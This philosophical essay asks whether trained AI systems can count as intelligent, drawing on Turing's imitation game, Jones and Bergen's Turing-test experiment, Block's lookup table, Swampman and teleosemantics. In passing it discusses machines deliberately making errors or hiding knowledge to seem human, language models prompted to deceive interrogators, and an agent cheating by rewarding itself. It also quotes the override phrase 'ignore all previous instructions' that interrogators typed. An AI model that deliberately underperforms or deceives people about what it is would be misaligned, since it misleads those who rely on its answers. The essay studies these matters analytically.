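People did not choose to feel hunger, fear or curiosity. Natural selection gave them these drives, and Heylighen himself says it has "equipped" organisms with their values. If a goal that comes from outside is not one's own, people have few or no goals of their own.

The critic may answer that selection is not an agent, whereas engineers choose an AI system's objective for their own purposes. But a goal can be an animal's own even if people bred it into the animal for their own benefit. For generations, shepherds bred border collies for their skill and eagerness at herding. The urge to herd now belongs to the dog, which will herd ducks or children without being told to and grows restless if it has nothing to herd.

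This reply works if the critic objects to where the goals came from, but it does not answer someone who says that the collie's goals are its own because the collie is a living thing that maintains itself. Still, it is not obvious what self-maintenance contributes to goals such as herding. A prisoner on hunger strike has a goal that is as much his own as anyone's, even though pursuing it threatens the processes that keep him alive. *Transforming Agency* accepts that human goals go beyond biological values, and suggests that a person's habits can also support an identity that actions express. This is a sensible extension, but it weakens the claim that only a body that makes its own parts can have goals. If habits can support such an identity, critics need to explain why only living things could have the right kind of habits.

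### Gershman's agent that sets its own objectives

Gershman's agent, which chooses its own goals, is the most direct attempt to build the ability that Jaeger says algorithms lack. Gershman calls the rule by which it chooses a *subjective function*, because the result depends on the agent's own state as well as on the task. In its simplest form, the agent gives each possible goal g the score

U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g),

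where V(g) is the reward the agent can expect if it pursues the goal, and V̂(g) is its current estimate of that reward. Rewards further in the future count for less.

For example, an agent might have three goals to choose from, with invented numbers for each. It has mastered the first, so the expected reward and its estimate are both 0.9 and the score is 0. The second is impossible, so the expected reward, the estimate and the score are all 0. For the third, the expected reward is 0.6 but the estimate is only 0.2, so the score is 0.4 and the agent pursues that goal. As it learns, its estimate rises towards 0.6, the score falls towards 0, and the agent switches to another goal. An agent that always chose the goal with the highest expected reward would keep repeating the one it had already mastered.

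The rule also prevents an agent that can choose its own rewards from cheating by giving every state a high reward. Once the agent expected a high reward everywhere, nothing could be better than expected, and its score would fall to 0.

Gershman thinks people choose some of their goals in a similar way. He cites a 2023 study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall. When an adult asked them to fetch one, most took a pencil within easy reach. When the adult invited them to play a game to get the pencil, they tended to choose one they had to jump for. Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable results because they learn more from them.

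Gershman says that the proposal is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and that nobody knows how well it would work with a very large range of possible goals. One difficulty is that an agent cannot look up the gap between its estimate and the true value, so it has to predict where it will do better than it expects.

If the agent works as intended, it will answer the objection that an artificial system can pursue only the particular goals that people give it. A critic who still objects that an engineer wrote the agent's rule must explain why inherited curiosity does not also disqualify a child. The critic can also say, correctly, that the agent does not maintain itself and has nothing to lose, and Gershman's proposal does not change that. But if the agent found problems that nobody had set it, worked out what mattered to each and solved them, having nothing to lose would not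 make its solutions any less intelligent, though it might be a reason to worry less about switching it off.

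## Language models that pass the Turing test

A critic can say that a system has the wrong origin, or no goals of its own, without looking at anything the system does. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted to judge machines by their conversation instead. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question of whether machines can think. Turing thought it absurd to answer this with a survey of how people use the words "machine" and "think", so he replaced it with a question about a game.

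### The imitation game

In Turing's original game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a human and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

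Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the contest, but the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The right answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

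A machine could fail the Turing test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does, and he called this objection very strong. He replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the imitation game well. He treated success as evidence of thought but did not treat failure as evidence against it.

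Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions.

### Equal treatment and Harnad's pen pal

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, but instead of withholding judgement about them, we follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

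Jefferson was partly concerned with consciousness, but Turing's reply applies to intelligence too. A teacher has no direct access to a pupil's reasoning and has to go by what the pupil says. Turing pointed out that examiners already use conversation to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner testing a machine in this way, with one question after another about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one.

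In 1992 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a longer version of the test, which *Deflating Deflationism* quotes. If we had corresponded with a pen pal for a lifetime, we could infer that he had a mind without ever having seen him. Harnad argued that if a machine could correspond with us in the same way, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it was a machine. *Deflating Deflationism* treats this inference as a sensible default, which we should give up if we find a special reason to think that the letters are misleading. Critics who make the objection from origin claim to have such a reason, namely that optimisation produced the machine.

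### Turing's child machine

Turing expected successful machines to be products of something very like optimisation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might write a program that could play the game, if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a faster method. Instead of imitating an adult mind, he suggested, programmers could imitate a child's mind and then educate it. They would be unlikely to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so they would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this search with evolution:

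| Evolution | Search for a child machine |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutations | Changes to that structure |
| Natural selection | Judgement of the experimenter |

Turing hoped the search would be quicker than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. An experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could also choose a change likely to correct it, rather than wait for a lucky mutation. Gradient descent has a similar advantage over random mutation.

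Turing proposed educating a machine partly through rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward. He had taught one such machine a few things, but did not consider the experiment a real success. He also thought that rewards and punishments carry too little information to be the only teaching method. In his example, a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Training on text avoids this problem because the text supplies the correct next token each time.

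Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. Earlier in the paper he said he wanted to allow machines whose operation their builders could not satisfactorily explain because they had used a "largely experimental" method.

A critic might accept the Turing test but say that a language model which passes it doesn't count because optimisation produced it. Turing himself recommended this kind of method for building a machine that could pass. His recommendation doesn't bind the critic, but her position is hard to keep consistent. By accepting the test, she accepts that conversation can be good enough evidence of thought when the interrogator doesn't know where the witness came from. She now needs an independent reason to think that training makes conversation misleading. Without one, she has to treat the same answers as evidence of intelligence if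 they come from a hand-written program and as no evidence if they come from a trained one. This seems the wrong way round, since a programmer is more likely to have thought of the answers in advance when the program is hand-written.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested four systems in the three-party version of the Turing test. Interrogators used a split screen to exchange messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

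Three of the systems were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 each played with two prompts. One told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. The other added a persona, a slightly nerdy and introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

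The percentages show how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would pick the AI system about half the time.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
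| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups, so interrogators took it for the human more often than they chose the actual human. A result near 50%, like LLaMa's, is harder to interpret, because interrogators who guessed at random would produce it too. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out, and interrogators usually spotted it, so they cannot all have been guessing.

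Turing's forecast is easier to meet than the criterion Jones and Bergen used. When the models had no persona, interrogators correctly identified the human in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa-3.1. Both figures are below the 70% in Turing's forecast, although the undergraduates alone scored 72% and 74%.

Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with the undergraduates, then repeated it with the Prolific workers. They registered their predictions for both studies in advance. They cite earlier three-party tests in which interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time. They suggest further tests with longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might produce a different result. Eight messages are also far fewer than Harnad's lifetime of letters.

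### What the interrogators were judging

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their choices were most often about linguistic style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation went. Some could only say that their choice felt right.

These reasons support the complaint that a pass measures deception rather than intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received the persona, a paragraph about slang and short replies, but its parameters stayed the same and it did not become twice as intelligent. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but scored slightly lower. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it did not know something tended to be right, so a model could improve its chances by hiding knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude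 that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and measures intelligence only indirectly.

They deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone. In the three-party game, a machine has to seem more human than a real person, and they argue that superficial features could make it fail but could not be enough to make it succeed. This does not follow, because an interrogator who judges only by style will choose the machine if its style is more convincing. Still, the models needed more than style, because they had to give relevant replies to whatever the interrogators typed. The experiment is good evidence that they could do this for about five minutes, but weak evidence that they could do anything more demanding.

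A related complaint is that people are too easily fooled. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators may have been gullible too, since ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its games. But many picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. They were comparing ELIZA with the polite chatbots they knew, so its failings looked human.

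In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no single Turing test. He distinguishes credulous judges, who have an ordinary conversation and notice nothing wrong, from incredulous ones, who are experts looking for a missing feature of intelligence. He suggests it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges. This is sensible, but his incredulous judges compare the system with an ideally intelligent human, a comparison many ordinary people would fail. An expert test could avoid this problem by keeping an ordinary person as the other witness.

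Experts would probably catch more machines. Interrogators in the experiment did best when they said something strange or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". An interrogator who sees a model obey that command can tell that it is a machine without learning how well it reasons.

### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the experiment) and David Danks used Turing's demand for equal treatment and claimed that current language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they rely on increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than a single decisive test. The lowest level is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they associate with the Turing test.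 The next is gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They say that language models have reached both levels, and that few humans reach the highest level, revolutionary scientific discovery.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes their central argument that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, not by looking inside their heads, and that "the same applies to artificial systems". They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

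This avoids the main weakness of the five-minute test, because a program can't win an olympiad medal through tricks of style such as leaving out full stops. But commenters on the Daily Nous post found other problems with the argument. Daniel Story noted that the four researchers define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics say that some of these tasks require a body, the researchers call this a bias towards humans, although their own definition uses humans as the standard. Elisa Freschi objected to their treatment of how much data language models need. The researchers argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good a player as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but they may well differ by Chollet's measure, the efficiency of learning.

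The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what intelligence is from how we could find out that something has it. The demand for equal treatment concerns only the second question. Spots are good evidence of measles, but measles itself is a viral infection, so a doctor may refuse to diagnose it in someone who has painted spots on his face. But the doctor can explain what measles is and how the spots got there without it. A critic who denies that trained systems are intelligent likewise has to explain what intelligence is and how the systems produce their behaviour without it.

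Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, argues that we know how language models work because people designed them, and that "statistical optimization of token prediction" is enough to explain their behaviour. He adds that we have no alternative explanation of human behaviour and do not need one. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it did.

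Like other arguments that a mental explanation is superfluous, this one relies on an overestimate of how much the training objective explains. Vannacci also says that the mechanisms of the human mind are not *yet* fully understood, so if neuroscientists one day explained them completely, people would no longer meet the condition he sets for machines. He could answer that people would still count as intelligent because our concept of intelligence comes from them. But then a complete explanation does not rule out intelligence, and he needs another reason to exclude language models.

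Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a more careful argument in the comments on Daily Nous. He says we are right to treat the same behaviour differently when we know it has a different source. We attribute intelligence to other people because we have good reason to think they produce their answers in much the way we do. A quick look is normally enough to tell that fruit in a grocery store was grown, but it would not be if we knew that many people had been making convincing fakes.

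Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that every real apple looks right, and so do nine out of ten fakes. If one apple in a thousand is fake, an apple that looks right is real with a probability of 99.9%. If half are fake, the probability is

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

The shopper is not biased if she trusts the apple less in the second shop, even though it looks the same in both. If she then cuts it open and finds flesh and pips, which only one in a hundred of the convincing fakes contains, the probability that it is real rises again, to about 99%. Knowing that there are fakes is a good reason to look more closely, and what she finds can outweigh her initial doubt.

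Maudlin is right that a system's origin can be evidence, but the objection from origin needs the stronger claim that the origin settles the matter. His example may also exaggerate the importance of origin, because whether an apple was *grown* is a question about its history. If the shopper wanted to know whether the apple was nourishing, its history would only be a clue. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence is more like being grown or being nourishing.

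Maudlin would find the inference from behaviour much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Selection would then have shaped the alien, so he does not object to optimisation as such. He distrusts a product of engineers that works differently from us, and he thinks that good answers alone could never remove the doubt, since a huge table of stored replies could in principle give them too.

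Quattrociocchi and colleagues report a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, and they answered confidently where people withheld judgement because the evidence was weak. This finding is more useful than knowing that optimisation produced the models, because it identifies a specific fault. But people can also be overconfident, and we count that against their judgement without concluding that they have no intelligence.

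### Whether critics have changed the requirement

Defenders of trained systems often complain that critics add a new requirement as soon as a machine meets the old one. Chess was thought to require intelligence until Deep Blue won, and then Saffo predicted that Go would be next. Now that language models can pass for human in conversation, critics ask for a body, reliability or the right kind of history.

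Adding a requirement to a test after someone passes it can be fair. Suppose a school tests whether its pupils can swim by asking them to cross a pool, and finds that some walked along the bottom. The school can reasonably move the test to the deep end, because it has learned how pupils could pass without swimming and because the new test applies to everyone. It would be unfair to keep the test in the shallow pool but refuse to pass pupils who had learned from a particular teacher.

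Jones and Bergen's interrogators relied heavily on style, so it is reasonable to ask for longer games with harder questions. But nothing in the experiment showed that training in itself makes good answers misleading, so the results don't support a requirement that the system not be a product of optimisation. Interrogators who took ELIZA for a human were just as wrong about what they were talking to, even though ELIZA had no training at all.

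Many critics have not changed their requirements. Jones and Bergen cite Keith Gunderson, who doubted in 1964 that fallible judges could make the test a good one, and Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. Also, if one critic demanded good chess in 1990 and another demands a body today, neither has changed position, although the field as a whole may seem to have changed its standard.

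Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence across many environments, as in Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, and that people who claim it has arrived have weakened the term. This is a fair criticism of claims that rest mainly on benchmark scores, but returning to Legg and Hutter's definition does not help a critic who objects to optimisation. They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of it. This seems right, since nobody judges a person's intelligence by their effect on national output.

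### What a consistent critic should have said beforehand

To tell whether a requirement is principled or improvised, we can ask what the critic would have said before anyone knew the results. The answer depends on which version of the objection she holds.

A critic who objects that the test is too narrow could have set the terms of a test in advance. She might have asked for two hours of conversation with expert interrogators, on subjects they chose, and said what score would satisfy her. The human witnesses would have to face the same questions. If a system then met the standard, she would have to accept the result or admit that she had chosen a bad test.

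A critic who objects that a trained system only optimises a function should have said what the system lacks and how to look for it. Pearl did something like this when he said that fitted systems learn only associations. If what is missing affects behaviour, good questions can test for it. If it doesn't, the critic should have said from the start that no conversation would be relevant.

The objection from goals also makes the result of the game unimportant. The experimenters prompted GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave the human witnesses the same instruction, so both were pursuing a goal that somebody else had set. The critic believes that the humans also had goals of their own, but the interrogator's verdict could not confirm or refute this.

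Defenders of the objection from origin should have made the boldest prediction, that no trained system would ever count as intelligent, however long it talked and whatever problems it solved. They could then ignore the fact that GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, but they could no longer cite language models' mistakes as support, because being trained would already rule out intelligence. They would also have to reject Turing's child machine and any trained machine that kept up a lifelong correspondence with someone.

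Suppose a woman has written to such a pen pal for forty years, and then learns that it is a language model. She might wonder whether it ever cared about her. But if it once found the mistake in a proof she had struggled with for months, its explanation of the mistake is still correct. Learning how it was made gives her a reason to check whether it copied the answer. If she learns that it did not, she has no reason to think that finding the mistake took less intelligence than she had supposed.

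## Two imagined cases: a conversation lookup table and a human duplicate without a history

Suppose instead that the woman's pen pal had copied every sentence it sent her. She would then have good reason to withdraw her praise. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that only copies but replies as sensibly as a person. He used it to argue for psychologism, the view that intelligence depends partly on inner processing.

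### Block's conversation machine

Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who write out all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. They then store the conversations in a machine.

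When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds every stored conversation that begins with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. For example, the interrogator might ask whether it is raining, and the machine might copy the reply "Only a little." If the interrogator then asks why Bertha's coat is so wet, the machine looks for conversations that begin with these three sentences and finds one that continues "I fell in the pond." It produces both replies without working out anything about rain, coats or ponds.

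The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, and the programmers could prepare it for a longer one by writing longer conversations. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the machine with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. His brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant, because the grandmasters thought of the moves.

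Block's example supports a specific form of the objection from mechanism, but not the objection from origin. Although the programmers' work explains everything clever that the machine types, Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. He denies that the machine is intelligent because it only matches strings and copies the next one. He does not require a machine to think as people do, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He also expects that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will do it by giving the machine ways of learning and solving problems, and he says that its intelligence would then be its own.

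### The size of the table

Suppose that the interrogator's first message is 500 characters long and uses only the 26 letters and the space. The number of possible messages is

27^500 ≈ 10^716.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one reply, storing the replies to the first message alone would take about 10^636 universes.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but the table would be unmanageably large even without them. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) limits the interrogator to the 10,000 most common words, a few invented words and some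 punctuation. He still estimates about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages, which gives more than 10^18,000 possible conversations if an hour contains 50 exchanges.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines a bachelor as a man who lives alone, an imaginary married man who lives alone is enough to refute the definition, whether or not such men exist. In the same way, an imaginary machine can refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. Block is right, so producing the right outputs is not enough for intelligence. But it does not follow that any real system produces its replies as his machine does.

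### Why people and trained models cannot be such tables

A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. The human genome, by Zador's calculation, contains at most 6 × 10^9 bits. The brain can store more than the genome because people learn, so the table below also includes the brain's 10^14 connections, at an assumed 10 bits each.

Even if each possible message took up only one bit, which is far too little to hold a reply, these stores could cover only very short messages.

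| Store | Bits | Longest messages, any characters | Longest messages, plausible English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 6 characters | 32 characters |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10^13 | 9 characters | 43 characters |
| Human brain | 10^15 | 10 characters | 49 characters |
| One bit per atom in the observable universe | 10^80 | 55 characters | 265 characters |

The last column uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per character, which implies roughly 2^n plausible texts of n characters.

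A person or a language model that can reply sensibly to almost any message of a few sentences therefore cannot have a stored reply for each one, and must generate replies from something far smaller than the table. So a trained system cannot be just an enormous lookup table, and for the same reason evolution cannot have put all our answers into our genes.

However, it does not show that any particular answer is new. Language models can reproduce passages from their training texts word for word, just as people can recite poems. Anyone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer still has to check whether the question, or a very similar one, was in the training data.

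### Shieber on what a conversation can prove

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that the Turing test can still give extremely strong evidence that a system is not such a machine.

He begins with the problem that a few good conversations might be luck. Suppose that a system replies sensibly in at least three quarters of k conversations chosen at random. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of such a good result would be less than

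e^(−k/16).

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. By the same reasoning, if we throw 1,000 darts at random at a board and three quarters land on red, we can be practically certain that more than half the board is red.

A system that relied on memory would need to store every conversation it could handle, including those nobody tried. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10^200 bits. Since log₂(10^200) is about 664, memory would run out after roughly 670 characters of English, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If his estimate of the universe's storage were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a conversation of under five minutes would still exhaust it.

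In a supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also considers that a machine cannot use information stored too far away for light to bring it back in time. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a terabit of data in every cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

Shieber's figures assume that conversations are random. Real interrogators return to the same few subjects, and those in Jones and Bergen's study mostly made small talk, so a system could do well with them and badly on other subjects. Shieber's conclusion is justified only if the interrogators also ask questions that few people would think of.

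Block and Shieber can both be right. Block refutes a definition, and a merely possible machine is enough to do that. Shieber asks what we should conclude about a system that actually passes the test, so he can ignore machines that would not fit in the universe. He says he has not shown that passing is sufficient for intelligence, only that Block's argument does not show it is insufficient.

### Why limited storage does not prove understanding

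A pocket calculator that multiplies eight-digit numbers can handle about 10^16 pairs. Its chip is far too small to hold a table of the answers, so it has to calculate each one, but nobody concludes that it understands multiplication. The fitted line y = 1.75x gives an answer for every number with a single parameter. There are many ways to generate an answer without looking it up, and the storage argument does not show which one a system uses.

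The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could exclude the table by requiring a system to avoid a combinatorial explosion in its search for replies. Block answered that this adds a condition on inner processing, which is what he had been arguing for. He also doubted that the condition was strong enough. He imagined a computer that holds a description of every neuron in someone's brain and calculates what that person would say. It needs no table of conversations, but Block suggested that it only simulates thinking.

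Block gave only part of an argument for this claim, and Shieber reports that Block later said it went too far. The claim is much less convincing than his verdict on the table, because the simulation would go through steps that correspond to those in the person's brain, while the table contains no such steps.

Block says intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admits he cannot say much about what this is. His machine clearly lacks it, but it is not clear that language models do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates the space left in a line, for example, it does more than copy, although this is a modest kind of richness.

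### McDermott's defence of the table

McDermott thinks people are too quick to call the table itself unintelligent. He asks us to suppose that cognitive scientists have written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program reads a message, updates its stored information and replies. He argues that if the program deserves to be called intelligent, we should hesitate to call a table we could derive from it unintelligent.

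The derivation uses a standard method of making programs faster, which is to do calculations in advance when their inputs are already known:

1. For each possible first message, calculate the program's reply and what it would know afterwards, and store both.
2. For each of these results, do the same for every possible second message.
3. Continue until the hour runs out, then discard everything except the replies.

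This produces a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the conversation so far is this, type that", which is equivalent to Block's table. The program gives the same replies as before, and each step follows a mechanical rule. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would have lost its intelligence.

But the lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, although no single strand made the difference. A more specific problem is that someone has to run the model of Aunt Bertha through every possible conversation to fill in the table, so any thinking could have taken place then. McDermott himself rules out a table made by actors who act out all the conversations, because it would merely transmit what the actors had thought. A table made by running an intelligent program seems to transmit that program's thoughts in the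 same way.

He is right, though, that using stored results doesn't by itself show that a system is unintelligent. People use them whenever they recall their multiplication tables. Block's machine is different because all it does is look up stored results.

### Davidson's Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, goes to Davidson's house and seems to carry on writing philosophy.

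Selection and learning shaped Davidson's brain but not Swampman's. The objection from origin therefore counts against Davidson and not against his copy. This does not imply that Swampman is intelligent, only that he escapes a charge that applies to every ordinary human. The result is very strange because, given the same faulty proof, both would find the mistake by the same steps in the same kind of brain.

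A similar accident could produce a language model. Suppose lightning struck a data centre and filled blank memory chips with the exact parameters of a trained model. The copy would give the same answers by the same calculations, but nobody would have trained it. A critic who rejects the original because optimisation produced it would need another reason to reject the copy, and that reason would apply to the original too.

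| | Replies sensibly | Works out its replies | Selection, learning or training shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman | Yes | Yes, if calculation by an identical brain counts | No |
| Accidental copy of a language model | Often | Yes, by calculation | No |

Both accidents are extremely unlikely, but so is Block's machine. A critic who claims only that trained systems are usually unintelligent can ignore the accidents, but one who claims that optimisation is incompatible with intelligence has to accept what that claim implies about them.

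Davidson denied that Swampman could think, on the grounds that Swampman has no history. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. When he makes the sound "house", he doesn't mean what Davidson means, because he did not learn the word from people who used it to refer to houses.

### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantics is a group of theories about what gives inner states their meaning, or content. The philosophers Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander, among others, developed it from the 1980s onwards. These theories also appeal to history, but mainly to a history of selection.

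The theory starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they made a noise. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why we can say it is failing. Selection therefore provides a standard that an organ can fail to meet.

Teleosemantics applies the same idea to states of the brain. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, and at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it. Selection favoured the mechanism behind the snap because it helped frogs catch food, so one can say the frog has made an error when it swallows a pellet. If the state that triggers the snap meant only "whatever causes this state", the frog could never be mistaken.

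Supporters disagree about what the state means. Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal needs to act successfully, which suggests that the state means food. Neander looks at what the visual system has the function of detecting, which suggests something small, dark and moving. Papineau connects the content of a belief with the conditions under which the actions it causes would satisfy the person's desires.

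On all these accounts, being a product of selection counts in favour of having thoughts, which is the opposite of what the objection from origin claims. Davidson's belief that his roof leaks can be true or false because selection and learning gave his brain states functions. Swampman's states have no such functions when he first leaves the swamp, so they are not about anything. If learning can also give states functions, he may acquire thoughts later.

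### Coelho Mollo and Millière on language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a language model's inner states and outputs could refer to things in the world when the model learned only from text. The problem's name refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that these models use to represent words. They conclude that some models have the causal and historical connections with the world that meaning requires, especially models that developers have trained further on human ratings. They also argue that cameras and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning.

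Teleosemantics helps explain why the ratings might matter. Suppose a model's inner state makes it answer "Lima" when someone asks for the capital of Peru. Raters prefer that answer because Lima is the capital, so training strengthens the state partly because of a fact about Peru. The state could then acquire the function of keeping the model's answers in line with that fact, much as the frog's state acquired one connected with food. If training had instead made the model answer "Cusco", the state would have failed to perform that function, and the answer would be the model's error as well as a false sentence.

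If this is right, Bender and colleagues were wrong to infer that a model trained on text has no access to meaning. The optimisation that critics cite against the model would help connect it to the world.

### Objections to the teleosemantic argument

Raters reward answers they believe and like, and these aren't always true. If they regularly prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know", training strengthens whatever produces the falsehood. A critic can therefore say that the states have the function of pleasing raters and are not about Peru. This objection is weaker where a computer checks the result, but computers can do this in only some subjects.

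The same difficulty arises for next-token training, where the reward depends on the text and not directly on the world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some models can refer to things in limited domains without training on ratings. The Othello model might be an example, since keeping track of the board helped it predict legal moves. But someone could also say that its states function only to predict the next item in a list.

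Another objection is that training may be too unlike natural selection to give anything a function, because natural selection works on a population and gradient descent adjusts a single model. But learning in a brain also adjusts a single system. If a theory allows that learning can give a person's states their functions, there is no obvious reason to exclude training.

Many philosophers reject teleosemantics because they find it incredible that Swampman could discuss philosophy all evening without having any thoughts. Papineau answers that the theory describes what beliefs actually are, just as chemistry describes what water actually is. Imagining a liquid that looks like water but has a different composition does not refute the chemistry. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory less useful for deciding whether machines have beliefs. If the theory describes only the beliefs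 that exist in evolved animals, a very different kind of system might have beliefs on some other basis, or have none despite its training.

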